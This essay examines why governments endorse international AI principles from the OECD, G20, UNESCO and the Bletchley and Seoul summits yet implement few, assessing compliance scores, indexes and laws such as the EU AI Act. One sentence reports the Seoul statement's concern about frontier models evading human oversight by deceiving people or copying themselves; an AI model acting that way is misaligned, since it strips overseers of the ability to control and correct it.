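# Why governments sign many AI principles and implement few, and what that predicts for safety commitments

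## What have governments signed, and what does signing oblige them to do?

Since 2019 governments have agreed a series of international texts on how people should build and use artificial intelligence, and nearly every country has endorsed at least one. The texts call for AI that is fair, transparent and safe, and the later ones add tests for the most powerful systems. Almost nothing in them is legally binding. The first came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that now has 38 member countries. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) found that 41 of the 46 governments that had accepted this text had a national AI strategy, but that arrangements for monitoring and evaluating those strategies were "still rare".

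Signing, in the broad sense, is any formal endorsement of an international text by a government. Domestic implementation is a law, budget, institution or enforced rule that puts the text into effect. A strategy document is only a step towards implementation, as is much of what governments publish as AI frameworks. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* cites figures from the Global Index on Responsible AI showing that 78% of such frameworks in the Global South are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

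There are three main explanations for the gap between signing and implementing. One is that signatures are cheap talk, statements a government can make without giving anything up or binding itself to anything. Another is that norms work slowly, through years of persuasion, imitation and pressure from peers and citizens. A third is that governments lack the staff, money, expertise or legal machinery to carry out their promises. Which explanation is right affects how long governments' promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are likely to last. Estimates of the gap also depend on who measures it, and some trackers report near-perfect compliance.

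### Soft law

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law because they state what governments expect of one another without creating legal obligations. The OECD's Council, on which the member governments sit, can adopt either a Decision, which legally binds every member that does not abstain, or a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. For AI, it chose a Recommendation. The notes to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe this as a political commitment, with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" it. An adherent is any government, OECD member or not, that has formally accepted the text. No court hears complaints that an adherent has done too little, and nobody has defined what doing its best would require.

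There is a respectable case for making the principles non-binding. *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's commentary on their 2024 update, argues that governments differ in culture, wealth and legal tradition, and that a non-binding text lets each of them adapt it "at a manageable pace". Such a text can also be changed faster than a treaty, which usually has to wait for national parliaments, often for years. That matters because the OECD had to rewrite its definition of an AI system within five years. But a government can hardly ever be in clear breach of a non-binding text. One that has done very little can say it is adapting the principles to national conditions, and that may even be true.

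Soft law can also become binding. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a treaty, both use the OECD's updated definition of an AI system.

"Signatory" is a loose word for a government that has adopted or adhered to one of these texts. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on behalf of the organisation's then 36 members, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania adhered as non-members. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that all 42 countries had "signed up", and Agence Europe wrote that they had "signed a joint text". Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) describes the kingdom as among the first countries to adopt a UNESCO text, although all of UNESCO's members adopted it on the same day.

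### The OECD's ten items and the G20's version of them

The OECD Recommendation has two lists of five items, the first of which contains values-based principles. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation should promote and implement these principles, but the principles mostly describe conduct by "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI systems.

- 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
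- 1.2 Respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them. AI actors should build in safeguards such as human oversight.
- 1.3 Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- 1.4 Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that risks undue harm.
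- 1.5 Accountability. AI actors answer for their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risk for as long as a system is in use.

The second list consists of recommendations to governments about their own policies.

- 2.1 Investing in AI research and development. Governments should consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment.
- 2.2 Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem, meaning data, computing power, connectivity and ways to share knowledge.
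- 2.3 Shaping an enabling, interoperable governance and policy environment. Governments should review their regulation, consider controlled trials of new systems, and work with other jurisdictions.
- 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation, through training and support for workers whom AI displaces.
- 2.5 International co-operation, including on technical standards and on indicators for tracking progress.

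The OECD's 2024 report calls all ten items "the OECD AI Principles", which is convenient but hides a large difference between the two lists. Governments can carry out the five recommendations themselves. Many would have paid for AI research and digital training without the Recommendation, so this spending has little depth, meaning that it requires little departure from what a government would have done anyway. The wording also gives governments latitude, since the phrase "as appropriate" occurs five times in the five recommendations. The values-based principles look vaguer, but to put them into effect a government would have to compel other people to act. For example, if a bank's software turns down a loan, somebody has to make the bank give the applicant grounds on which to contest the refusal, which the bank may not want to do. A count of policies across all ten items can therefore be high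 because of research grants alone.

The G20, then 19 countries and the European Union, took up the OECD principles within weeks, which brought in China and India, neither of which was an OECD adherent. Its digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019 and agreed an annex in which the G20 (2019) "supports" the values-based principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments. In diplomatic usage, to take note of something is to acknowledge that it exists, so the G20 declined to endorse outright the items that governments could most easily have carried out themselves. The ministers' covering statement (G20, 2019) describes the annex as non-binding and the recommendations as guidance for policy makers to consider. G20 leaders, meeting in Osaka later that month, welcomed "the non-binding G20 AI Principles".

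Ministers went somewhat further in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency. In the communiqué in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, they supported both lists, and each government committed to advancing the principles "in accordance with national priorities". The verb is firmer, but the qualifier leaves governments ample room not to act.

The OECD and G20 texts no longer match. In May 2024 the OECD Council revised its Recommendation, partly in response to generative AI, and added the provision about overriding or retiring a dangerous system. The G20's 2019 annex has no such provision.

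The number of governments adhering to the OECD text has grown slowly, from 42 in May 2019 to 46 in December 2023. The 46 were the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's overview page now lists 47, as does its commentary on the 2024 update, though the commentary's total includes the European Union. In June 2025 the Saudi Gazette counted Saudi Arabia as one of ten non-member adherents, which would make 48. The totals probably differ because only some include the European Union.

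### UNESCO's recommendation and the Global Partnership

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) has a far larger membership, with 193 states in 2021. On 23 November of that year, its General Conference, the assembly of all members, adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) by consensus, meaning that no member objected. There was no roll-call vote or list of signatures, so a government could endorse the text by staying silent.

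The members agreed to a text that is both more ambitious and more optional than the OECD's. They are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", but by taking "whatever legislative or other measures may be required", which clearly includes new laws. It covers subjects from education and culture to gender equality and the environment. It also opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and China was among the members that allowed its adoption. Either China reads that clause narrowly or it did not expect the clause to constrain it.

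The United States had no say because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023. Two years after rejoining, it gave notice that it would leave again at the end of 2026. It is wrong to speak of 193 signatories, both because no country signed and because the country that is home to most of the leading AI companies did not take part.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an organisation that governments join, whereas all the other instruments are texts that they endorse. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020 to bring officials and outside experts together on responsible AI. It merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. According to the OECD, it had 46 member countries after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, but China is not a member.

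OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the current conditions for joining GPAI. A new member must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, pay €20,000 a year, and show "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI" at home and abroad. Only the last condition concerns domestic policy, and the existing members decide by consensus whether an applicant has met it. The adherence requirement gives governments a practical reason to accept the OECD text, because doing so helps them qualify for membership. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 and became a member eight months later. India entered under earlier terms as a founding member and has chaired GPAI, but it was not among the OECD's adherents at the end of 2023.

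### Bletchley and Seoul

The remaining texts deal with frontier AI. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, including safety tests and more openness from developers. They also accepted that national approaches might differ.

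The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts for governments. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources provides both in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, in which they support one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. An annex states a "shared ambition" to link these institutes in an international network.

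A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is the more specific of the two. They "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models available in their countries. They name models that could help non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also plan to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

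*New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK Government's press release of the same day, described this as 27 nations that "commit to work together on severe AI risks". The statement itself was worded more carefully. In the part on safety, the ministers recognise, acknowledge, affirm, encourage and plan. They are "committed" only in the parts on innovation and inclusivity, to such things as AI education and easier access to AI resources for small firms. Sixteen companies made separate promises in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more concrete than anything the governments took on.

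### Who endorsed what

The table shows which of the instruments each of eight governments has signed or joined. The OECD column is based on the list of adherents at the end of 2023, and the GPAI column on the 2026 membership.

| Government | OECD Recommendation (2019) | G20 principles (2019) | UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | GPAI (from 2020) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Declaration (2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) |
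|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Not a member at the time | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Endorsed, though not an OECD member | Yes | Not a member; its states are | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | Founder | Yes | No | Yes |
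| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes, as a non-member | Yes | Yes | Joined later | Yes | No | No |

Smaller groups sometimes agree on more demanding texts, but not always. The arrival of China, India and others at the G20 coincided with weaker language on what governments should do than the OECD had used. At Seoul, however, the 27 countries signed a more detailed text than the ten did.

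A "no" in the table is also hard to interpret. India may be missing from the Seoul Declaration only because few countries were invited to the leaders' session. China's absence from the Ministerial Statement is more notable, because Chinese officials were in Seoul and took part in that day's discussions. Withholding a signature suggests that a government expects signing to have some consequence, but its reasons may be diplomatic and unrelated to how hard the commitments would be to carry out.

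### Who has to report

No court enforces these texts, so any pressure to comply has to come from somebody checking. The texts require little reporting. The OECD Recommendation requires the organisation's Digital Policy Committee to report to the Council within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. The first report is due by 2029, and the next could wait until 2039. In the meantime, the OECD invites national contact points to update a survey of their AI policies twice a year. The G20 ministers of 2020 attached a list of examples of national policies.

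UNESCO's members have the only real legal duty in the set, which comes from UNESCO's constitution, a treaty. Each member must submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities, normally within a year, and report on what it has done in response when the General Conference asks for reports. A member could comply in full without implementing the recommendation, as long as it reported that it had done nothing to implement it.

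GPAI members are supposed to keep meeting the conditions of entry after they join, but those conditions do not include regular reports on domestic policy. The Seoul texts do not require governments to report either. Their nearest thing to a deadline is the ambition to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the summit in France, and no government had to account for it individually. Most of what is known about implementation therefore starts with surveys in which governments describe their own policies and choose what to include.

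## How can anyone tell whether a signed principle has been implemented?

Because governments choose what to report, several groups of researchers have tried to grade them from outside, with widely different results. One group found that every G20 member fully kept its 2023 promise on AI, while another rated the United States a middling performer. Both may be right, because the groups disagree about how much a government must do for a principle to count as implemented.

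### Scoring the G20's promises

After each G20 summit, the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto picks some of the leaders' promises and checks, about a year later, what every member has done about them. A sister group does the same for the G7. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers average the scores and turn the average into a percentage:

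percentage = (average + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of −1 converts to 0%, 0 to 50% and +1 to 100%. The G20 would therefore score 50% if every member did just enough to count as partly complying.

In Rome in October 2021, G20 leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups. *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) gave ten members +1, for full compliance: Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Nine members got 0 and South Africa got −1. The average is (10 − 1) ÷ 20, or 0.45, which converts to 72.5%, reported as 73%. A reader who saw only the percentage might not realize that just half the members had fully complied.

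To keep this promise, a member needed "strong actions" in five areas of policy, at least some of them aimed at small firms and start-ups. A strong action was a concrete step backed by resources such as money, legislation or new institutions. Declarations and talks with other governments did not count, however many there were.

However, the five spheres were the OECD's five recommendations to governments, which include research funding and training. In 2019 the G20 had only taken note of these recommendations. The scoring left out the values-based principles, which are the first half of what the leaders had promised to implement. China and the United States therefore got full marks without anyone checking whether people in either country can challenge an AI system's output.

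Canada and Germany scored only 0. Under the rules, a member could score 0 either for strong action in a single sphere or for action in all five that included nothing specifically for small firms. The average doesn't distinguish between these very different records.

The evidence for a +1 could also be only loosely connected to AI. Argentina's entry includes an AI project in education, but also general grants to technology companies and 950 million pesos for 68 regional "knowledge economy" hubs. A government that wanted to modernise its industry would have done most of this without the G20 AI Principles.

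At the New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders promised to work together to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gives all 20 members a compliance score of +1, or 100%. Its guidelines list "verbal reference affirmation and assigned follow-up" among the actions that could count, so a government could get credit for speaking in favour of cooperation. Governments did not need to start a new initiative to promote cooperation, and a single action could satisfy both halves of the promise if it concerned international rules for AI.

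Under this method, endorsing one international text counts as evidence that a government has kept its promise about another. Argentina's entry lists a United Nations resolution on AI, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose text Argentina helped to adopt. It also includes a seminar on web accessibility, a regional conference, and Argentina's membership of a group of countries that support a voluntary code of conduct.

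The rise from 73% to 100% is not evidence of progress, because the 2021 rules expressly excluded much of what earned full marks in 2023. South Africa went from the lowest score to the highest, and could have done so without passing a law or spending any money on AI. It would be unfair to blame the researchers for this, since the leaders had promised to talk and did.

The researchers' choice of promise also mattered. The compliance report's only chapter on AI covers the promise to cooperate. In New Delhi the leaders also reaffirmed the AI Principles and committed to an approach to regulation that would favour innovation while taking account of risks. Holding a conference would have been much weaker evidence of keeping either of those commitments.

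### Depth, and what would have happened anyway

Scholars of international law and politics had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Some had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people suppose. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed that compliance was generally high, but argued that this was often because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

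In their terms, such treaties lack depth. Each party has more to gain by cheating on a deep agreement, so such agreements should need stronger enforcement. If that is right, a good record of keeping shallow promises is poor evidence of how governments would treat a demanding one.

Suppose a government would spend $100 million a year on AI research whatever it signed. If it promises at least $90 million, it will comply fully and the promise will have changed nothing. If it promises $200 million and spends $150 million, it will have broken its promise but spent $50 million more on research than it otherwise would have. The second promise has a depth of $100 million and an effect of $50 million. A compliance score compares what the government did with what it promised. Calculating depth or effect also requires an estimate of what the government would have done anyway, which compliance reports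 do not provide.

Full compliance doesn't prove that a promise is shallow, since governments sometimes keep difficult promises. Shallow promises can also be useful, as when governments agree on a common definition of an AI system. But the wording of the Rome promise gives good reason to suspect that it is shallow. It commits governments to "advance" implementation without specifying how much or by when, and most governments with a research budget could claim to be doing that already.

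Nobody can observe what a government would have done without signing, but the dates occasionally settle whether signing caused an action. Two of the grants in Argentina's entry for 2021 date from 1 November, the day after the leaders issued the Rome declaration. Another item is money that a ministry allocated over the course of 2021, five-sixths of which had passed before the declaration. The seminar in Argentina's 2023 entry took place 11 days after the New Delhi declaration. Governments do not usually design grant schemes in a day, so the promises can hardly have caused these actions, although the researchers followed their own rules in counting them.

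Most cases are harder to judge. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives figures for public contracts on AI between 2013 and 2024. The United Kingdom committed $1.6 billion, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. The series starts six years before the OECD principles, so some of this spending clearly wasn't a response to them. Germany made about 40% of its commitments in 2024 alone, but the texts it had signed may not be the reason. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave governments everywhere another reason to spend more on AI.

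The usual way to account for such a common shock is to compare governments that signed with similar governments that did not, before and after the signature. Few suitable comparisons exist for AI principles. Every UNESCO member supported its recommendation, which leaves only non-members such as the United States, whose AI industry is unlike any other country's. Many more governments have stayed outside the OECD Recommendation, but they are poorer on average than its adherents and would probably have had fewer AI policies anyway.

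Differences in when governments signed help a little. A researcher could check, for example, whether Saudi Arabia's policy changed direction after it adhered to the OECD text in June 2025. But a government may adhere because it is already planning the policies that the text recommends, in which case its policies would improve after it signed without the signature having caused the improvement.

A law may also copy a definition from one of the texts, or officials may cite the text in a memo. Such records are better evidence of influence than timing is, but they may show little more than influence over the wording. The EU, for example, would very probably have passed its AI Act even if the OECD had never written the definition that the Act borrows.

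### The OECD and CAIDP indexes

A composite index combines many indicators into one score, which allows finer distinctions than a three-point scale. Most well-known AI indexes do not try to measure whether governments keep their promises. *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (Portulans Institute, 2025) compares how the main ones choose and weight their indicators. Its examples include the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness and a Stanford tool that measures the "vibrancy" of national AI sectors. Levy Yeyati (2025) found that leading readiness indexes diverge and often reward formal strategies and patents, which he argues puts Latin America and the Caribbean at a particular disadvantage. A government can therefore rise in such an index just by publishing a strategy.

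Two indexes relate more directly to the principles. The OECD published the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026 to help governments track how far they have implemented the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD's technical paper, the index groups 28 AI-specific indicators under the five recommendations to governments. It again omits the values-based principles.

In an earlier outline of the *AI Index*, the OECD proposed to cover all ten principles and assess how trustworthy countries' AI policies were, in time for the 2024 review of the Recommendation. The published index came almost two years after that review and left out the values-based principles, perhaps because research spending is much easier to count than fairness. Diplomacy may also have played a part. The OECD presented the method and results five times to its working party on AI governance, where member governments have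 seats, and few governments would welcome a grade for their respect for human rights.

The OECD's descriptions of the index are not entirely consistent. The technical paper presents it as a way to assess countries' implementation of the Recommendation, but on its website the OECD says the index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. It also advises care when comparing years, because the indicators and data may change.

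That caution makes sense because of how composite indexes are built. The compiler first has to put unlike quantities, such as a sum of money and a count of policies, on a common scale. If a country has no figure for an indicator, the compiler estimates (imputes) one. The compiler then decides how much weight to give each indicator, and those weights can determine which countries rank highest.

Suppose country A scores 0.9 for research and 0.3 for governance, while country B scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, A leads 0.60 to 0.55. If governance counts twice as much as research, B leads about 0.57 to 0.50, even though neither government has done anything differently.

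Some of the index's indicators come from the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, whose policy database depends partly on what governments submit. More basically, the index covers only OECD members, all of which adhere to the Recommendation. Without non-adherents for comparison, it cannot show whether adhering made any difference. A Ukrainian summary of the technical paper, the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), does report significant differences between adhering countries and between components in the results for 2023 and 2024.

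The other index comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, which judges whether countries' AI policies match democratic values. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covers 80 countries in almost 1,500 pages. More than 1,000 participants in the group's policy clinics contributed to it, so the assessments do not come from the governments themselves. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom ranked highest. The 2026 edition rates 90 countries on 12 metrics and sorts them into five tiers, according to CAIDP's founder (Rotenberg, 2026).

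CAIDP's metrics have included whether a country has endorsed the OECD principles and, separately, whether it is implementing them. Others cover the UNESCO recommendation, independent oversight of AI and a legal right to algorithmic transparency. In past editions, each metric earned a full point for yes, half a point for partly and nothing for no, so a government could gain as much by endorsing the OECD principles as by setting up an independent body to oversee AI. Because the total score combines signing with implementing, the answers to individual questions are more useful for studying the gap between the two.

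CAIDP has also revised its metrics, for instance to include a resolution by privacy regulators on generative AI, so a country's score can change when its policies have not. The group also campaigns on AI policy. It calls for global support for the Council of Europe's AI convention and has opposed federal attempts to override American states' AI laws. Its metrics reflect what CAIDP thinks a democratic government should do, which goes well beyond the OECD text. This does not make its ratings wrong, and readers can check them using the more than 7,000 footnotes in the 2025 edition.

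The table compares the two G20 scores with CAIDP's results for five countries.

| Country | G20 promise of 2021 | G20 promise of 2023 | CAIDP index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0 | +1 | Top five in 2025, top tier in 2026 |
| South Korea | 0 | +1 | Top five in 2025 |
| Japan | +1 | +1 | Top five in 2025, top tier in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | Top five in 2025, top tier in 2026 |
| United States | +1 | +1 | Middle of the ranking in 2026 |

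Canada and South Korea scored lower than the United States on the 2021 G20 promise but higher in CAIDP's index. The scores are from different years, and policy changed in all three countries between them, but the difference in what they measure probably explains most of the reversal. A country that spends heavily on AI research and regulates AI lightly will score well if the graders look for investment and badly if they look for rights and oversight. The OECD.AI Index uses the same five headings as the 2021 G20 score, so it should also tend to favour countries that invest heavily.

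The American result also leaves unclear whose actions count as implementation. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, reports that the country's middling position in what is evidently the CAIDP index may be due to laws that individual states passed while the White House was turning towards deregulation. The federal government, not the states, adhered to the OECD Recommendation. If California passes a law on AI transparency, Americans may get the transparency the principle describes, but it is hard to see this as the federal government keeping its commitment.

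### A ladder of evidence

No single score can show whether a government has implemented a principle, so it is more informative to ask what kind of evidence there is that it has acted. This evidence can be roughly ranked from weakest, a strategy, to strongest, a changed outcome. The table applies this ranking to the OECD's transparency principle, using the earlier example of the bank whose software turns down a loan.

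| Rung | What the government can point to | In the case of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A document that states an aim | The national AI strategy calls for explainable AI |
| Institution | A body responsible for the aim | A financial regulator takes charge of banks' use of AI |
| Budget | Money and staff to pursue it | The regulator hires people who can examine credit models |
| Statute | A binding duty | The law requires banks to give rejected applicants their reasons |
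| Enforcement | Officials or courts that apply the duty | The regulator orders a bank to stop using a model it cannot explain |
| Changed outcome | A difference in what happens to people | Applicants get reasons they can use, and some get errors corrected |

An institution, a budget or a statute counts as domestic implementation, while a strategy does not. But any of these can exist only on paper, as when an agency has no powers or a law has no one to apply it. Enforcement is stronger evidence because it usually means that someone has had to do something they didn't want to do. The 2021 G20 rules called for evidence from roughly the middle of the ladder, but a member could satisfy the 2023 rules without reaching the first rung.

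Most of the available evidence concerns the lower rungs. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* summarises an OECD finding that member countries are better at setting strategy than at implementing and monitoring it. The finding concerns governments' own use of digital technology, including AI, and the OECD's measure of progress in that area is partly based on readiness. In the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, "AI maturity" means how prepared central governments are to use AI, and it has improved in most member countries.

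The pattern extends beyond the OECD. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) discusses a 43-indicator index of AI governance by a group of Chinese research institutions. It describes many middle-income countries as intending to make policy but struggling to enforce and coordinate it. In some places, officials have discussed regulation without giving any agency a mandate to implement it.

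Governments do not always climb the ladder in order. American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down since the 1970s, decades before the United States had an AI strategy or the OECD principles existed. This requirement counts as a statute on the ladder and gives applicants some of what the transparency principle describes, but it cannot be an effect of signing. A measure's place on the ladder therefore doesn't show whether the signature produced it. Showing that requires estimating what the government would have done if it had not signed.

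The top two rungs are also the hardest to observe. If a regulator has never penalised a bank, the banks may all be obeying the law or the regulator may not be checking. To show a changed outcome, someone would need to know how many applicants received usable reasons before and after the law, and governments rarely collect such figures.

What counts as implementation depends on what the government promised. A government that promised to invest in AI research has done most of what it promised once it budgets the money, and it does not also owe a statute. A government that promised to create an AI safety institute must first set one up, though an institute with no staff would be a poor way to keep the promise. UNESCO's clause against social scoring and mass surveillance may require a government to stop something its own agencies want to do, and a strategy or a new office is not enough to show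 that it has stopped.

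## What did governments do after endorsing the OECD and G20 principles?

The OECD's own account of implementation is the most favourable. In its 2024 report, the OECD counted 850 AI policy initiatives that the 46 adherents and the European Union had reported by that January. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by the time of the report 41 adherents had one and three more were writing theirs. Several governments told the OECD that they had drawn directly on its principles. For example, Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye used them in their strategies, and Denmark and Ireland built them into guidelines for public bodies.

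Governments did a good deal after 2019, but the total of 850 initiatives gives little indication of which principles they acted on. The OECD gave rough counts for only four of the ten principles: 400 initiatives on the digital ecosystem for AI, 290 on research, over 200 on skills, and over 300 on inclusive growth and well-being. It gave none for fairness, transparency, safety or accountability. The first three counts add up to more than 850, so some initiatives must appear under more than one heading. On human rights and fairness, the OECD found that adherents had issued "primarily non-binding guidelines".

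It nevertheless concluded that the evidence "indicates progress" on all ten principles. It never specified what would count as a lack of progress, so it is hard to see how any principle could have failed.

Adherents reported about 18 initiatives each to the database, while the 23 jurisdictions that had not adhered reported 170 in total, or about seven each. But adherents also tend to be richer, so adhering may explain little of the difference. Strategies have also spread well beyond the adherents. Stanford HAI found that emerging economies produced more than half of the new national strategies in 2024, but cautioned that such counts measure governments' intentions rather than their achievements.

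The OECD's examples of laws are more informative than its totals. Under transparency it listed about a dozen measures, but several are older than the principles. Norway's Public Administration Act dates from 1967, France's Digital Republic Law dates from 2016, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Canada's rules on automated decisions by federal agencies took effect in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its text. Other examples were not yet law, including the EU's AI Act and two Canadian bills that Parliament never passed. The OECD described one of the Canadian bills as though it were in force.

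Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 is a better example, because Spain passed it after endorsing the OECD principles and it requires companies to inform workers' representatives about algorithms that affect working conditions. But the law grew out of a dispute over whether delivery riders were employees, which Spain would probably have needed to settle even if it had not endorsed the principles.

### An audit of the same database

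In August 2022, Susan Aaronson, a digital governance scholar at George Washington University, went through the OECD's database to find out whether governments had checked that their AI programmes worked. At the time, 61 countries and the EU were reporting to the database.

The database listed 814 initiatives, or 780 without four duplicates and about 30 blank entries. Governments said they had evaluated 48 of these. Aaronson looked for all 48 evaluations and found four, covering about 0.5% of the usable initiatives. Three more were labeled evaluations but had no methodology, and 27 had no link. Of the remaining 14, eight linked to ordinary reports, three to error pages, two to government websites without the evaluation, and one to a Japanese document that Aaronson could not translate effectively.

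She judged the four evaluations useful and credible, though not completely independent. She also found mismatches between the database and governments' own websites, including public consultations with no record on those websites.

The audit is better evidence of poor record-keeping than of how often governments evaluate their programmes. The officials who report to the OECD do not always know what every agency in their country is doing, so some evaluations may not have been reported. Aaronson also used a fairly strict definition, counting a document as an evaluation only if it examined whether a programme had met its objectives, not if it just reported on activities. But taxpayers would want to know whether those objectives were met, and governments had themselves claimed to have 48 such evaluations.

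OECD staff who read an early draft replied that most of the initiatives had started in 2019 or 2020, so it might be too soon to evaluate them. This was a fair point about the newer programmes, but Aaronson answered that others had been running for decades.

Enough time has passed to test the OECD's reply. In 2026 the OECD published survey results on how its members used AI in government in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2024, a programme from 2019 was about five years old. Only 10 of the 36 countries surveyed, or 28%, reported any study of the financial or other effects of their AI systems. Four had measured them across a sector of government, and six across government as a whole. Germany and the United States did not take part.

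Digital Watch described the 28% as countries that "systematically assess" these effects, which is too generous. A country could qualify with one study of one system, even if that study was a forecast.

Unlike Aaronson's audit, the survey counts countries rather than initiatives and leaves out programmes such as research grants. Still, if governments had only needed more time, more than 10 should have produced at least one study by the end of 2024. The OECD also found that only about one in four members evaluates the results of its digital investments in general. Governments seem to neglect evaluating digital projects whether or not they involve AI, and more time is unlikely to change that.

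### AI laws in Europe, South Korea and Japan

The European Union has passed the most demanding AI law of the eight governments compared earlier. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It also regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, which covers much of the OECD's values-based principles.

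The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The table follows the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
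| 2 December 2026 | Further bans that lawmakers added in 2026, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. By then the EU had postponed the rules. Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) dates the member governments' final approval to 29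 June. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment that delayed the rules only gave the EU more time and did little to fix this problem. The EU could postpone the rules again if the remaining standards are late, but it would have to pass another law.

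Europeans who are refused a loan by a bank's software can demand an explanation now, without waiting until December 2027, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people can require a company to explain how it reached an automated credit assessment. The ruling is near the top of the ladder of evidence, but the court was applying the GDPR, which the EU adopted three years before the OECD principles.

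The EU's AI Act borrows the OECD's definition of an AI system, but the EU began its own work on AI ethics before the OECD Recommendation of May 2019. The Commission convened an expert group in 2018, and the group published ethics guidelines in April 2019.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes AI for loan screening, must also manage its risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain its results as far as technically feasible. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

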